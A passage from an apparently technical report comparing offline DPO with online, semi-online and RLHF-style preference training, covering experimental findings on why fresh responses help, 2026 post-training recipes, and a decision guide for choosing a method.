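Training on fresh responses can cause problems of its own. In the mathematics runs, responses sometimes became much shorter and accuracy fell, particularly when Lanchantin and colleagues left the reference model fixed and trained quickly. In the chat runs, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, so they chose checkpoints by reward divided by length. The policy's next-token distributions also narrowed sharply during online mathematics training, and adding a term to keep them broad did not reliably help.

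Changes in response length during online training would also affect length-normalised DPO, because its penalty weakens as responses grow. If the policy's responses double in length, the effective penalty halves, even with the same settings. None of these studies compares normalised and plain DPO online.

Results also depend on which tasks supply the fresh responses. Online DPO on chat alone lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3% and gave slightly better chat results than training on chat alone.

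Lanchantin and colleagues succeeded on mathematics, whereas iterated DPO failed on the programming tasks used by Xu and colleagues. One possible reason is how the two teams handled prompts the model could not solve. Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response, which the policy might never have written, while Lanchantin and colleagues skipped the prompt.

### Why fresh responses help

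The advantage of online training is puzzling when the reward model learned from the same preference pairs as the offline policy, because scoring new responses adds labels but no new human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under idealised conditions, RLHF and offline training have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards.

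In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) investigated whether differences in the training responses explain the gap. They used the IPO loss, without length normalisation, for both online and offline training. An 11B model was used in place of human judges, and the policy and the preference model that labelled its new responses each had 770 million parameters. On four tasks, online training generally gave a higher win rate at the same KL divergence and a higher peak win rate. Both kinds of training eventually over-optimised. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

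They then saved every pair from an online run as an offline dataset. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run by construction. Training on them in shuffled order did little better than training on the original offline data on three of the four tasks, although it nearly closed the gap with online training on the fourth. Broader coverage alone therefore cannot explain the advantage of online training. The order matters because a pair is most useful when it addresses something the policy currently does. Slight shuffling did no harm, which fits the later success of semi-online DPO.

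Offline training improved the SFT model only slightly even when both responses in each pair came from a strong policy at the end of an online run. Data resembling the SFT model's own responses worked better. Tang and colleagues also found that online policies ranked fewer than half of the original pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 70% for offline policies, but wrote better responses. This is another reason not to choose a model by its implicit reward accuracy.

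Swamy and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that a reward model may be easier to learn than a policy. A policy has to generate every token of a good summary, while a reward model only has to recognise a good summary. RLHF first learns a simple rule for judging responses, then searches only the policies that do well under that rule, which is a smaller search than going through all policies.

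To test this, they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with plain DPO throughout. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and a reward model trained on the original pairs picked the best and worst. Online DPO beat offline DPO with the same number of updates. A further round starting from the offline DPO model also improved that model, without new human labels. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that more data simply makes the optimisation easier.

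The reward model also ranked held-out pairs more accurately than the policy's implicit reward, although both started from the same SFT model and learned from the same data. Forcing the reward to be a sum over tokens lowered accuracy, and adding the reference model lowered it further. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as one of equal size, as one would expect if judging summaries is simple.

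Neither explanation is sufficient by itself. Tang's shuffled data kept the labels from the online run, so a better judge cannot explain why shuffling removed most of the benefit. In Swamy's experiments, one round of new responses was enough for a gain, so constant refreshing isn't essential. When the original pairs already came from the SFT model, the first online round only matched offline DPO, but a further round of responses from the DPO model still helped. Most plausibly, the reward model is the better judge, and its judgements are most useful on responses close to the policy's current outputs.

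Lanchantin's experiments do not settle the dispute, because their reward signals supplied new information. The answer checker verified whether each new solution was correct, and the chat reward model was trained on other data. This new information may also explain the large gains.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, examine a third explanation, the limits of what each network can represent. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, their results are:

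| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot represent the optimum | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

The one-parameter example at the start of this report belongs in the lower left. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO cannot always close the gap there, even with carefully designed sampling. If both networks have the same limitations, RLHF and offline DPO are equally good, and online DPO can beat both. DPO has the advantage when the reward model is small or poorly trained, because the policy can learn from the preferences directly.

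RLHF can also do better than DPO with limited data when the reward depends on only a few features. If k of d features matter, DPO's error after n comparisons is at least proportional to d/n, while the error of a reward model fitted by searching for the best k features is about k log(d)/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, these are 1,000/n and 69/n, so, ignoring constants, RLHF needs about one-fourteenth as many comparisons.

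That search is impractical for large problems. A more practical estimator has a weaker guarantee, proportional to the square root of k log(d)/n. In this example, that is below DPO's figure only when there are fewer than about 14,500 comparisons. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator. The result shows how a separate reward model could save data, but not how much it saves for a language model.

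### What developers use in 2026

In his course, Lambert says that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one. He thinks it works especially well in recipes that combine data from many teacher models, and may add less in cleaner recipes. He also believes that most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. This is an experienced developer's opinion, not a controlled result, but it agrees with the experiments on online training.

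Several open recipes have kept DPO. Hugging Face used it on reasoning traces after SFT for SmolLM 3, as did Ai2 for Olmo 3. For Nemotron 3, Nvidia combined it with a loss that classifies individual responses as good or bad. The LFM2 recipe used the length-normalised form on partly fresh data. In 2026, the recipes for Limite 1B and LLM-jp-4 also included a DPO stage. The Olmo 3, LFM2 and Limite 1B recipes followed DPO with reinforcement learning, using it as a low-compute intermediate step rather than a replacement for online training.

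The alternative to DPO at the frontier has moved beyond InstructGPT's three-stage recipe. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes how DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the centre of post-training in 2025. In 2026, developers began to train a specialist model for each domain and combine them into one. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced this approach, and Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use it.

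The combining step is on-policy distillation. The student model generates a response, and a specialist teacher model computes the probability of each token. Training usually minimises the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, which is the penalty from the RLHF objective with the teacher in place of the reference model and no separate reward. This provides feedback on every token of the student's newly generated responses, but it needs a teacher that is already good at the task.

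Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, writes that post-training went from a fairly light process to the main driver of frontier progress in 18 months. He cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training will take up 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute by the end of 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. Much of that compute goes to long tasks. At Microsoft AI, the median response took 2 minutes for instruction-following and 93 minutes for software engineering, so the case for using offline training to save compute depends greatly on the task.

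### A decision guide

| Situation | First choice | When to change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference pairs and a small budget | Offline DPO; the length-normalised form if chosen responses are clearly longer | Chat results stop improving across several settings |
| Pairs from unfamiliar models, but a judge is available | Sample new pairs from the SFT model, then run offline DPO | A second round of sampling still brings a clear gain |
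| A good reward model and enough GPUs to generate regularly | Semi-online DPO, refreshing every 5 to 10 updates for chat | Length or KL divergence rises without better responses |
| Answers that a program can check | Semi-online DPO or GRPO | The model almost never succeeds; use easier prompts or more SFT first |
| Highest quality, with an experienced team | Online reinforcement learning, often after a DPO stage | The reward rises but independent tests get worse |
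| Strong specialist teachers | On-policy distillation | The student has to surpass its teachers |

A team with a limited budget should usually work on its data before its choice of algorithm. In Ivison's experiments, changing the dataset made a far larger difference than changing from DPO to PPO. Based on Tülu 3's training compute, the GPU-hours for one PPO run would be enough for a careful DPO search over β, the learning rate and several data mixes.

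A single round of iterated DPO can show, with little extra work, whether online training is worthwhile. The developer samples responses from the best DPO checkpoint, labels them with the available judge or reward model, and trains again with that checkpoint as the new reference. An independent judge should compare the two models, because the judge or reward model that supplied the labels will tend to favour the newer one. If the gain is larger than the variation between training runs, semi-online DPO is the natural next step. Otherwise, a better judge or new prompts will probably help more than a new algorithm.
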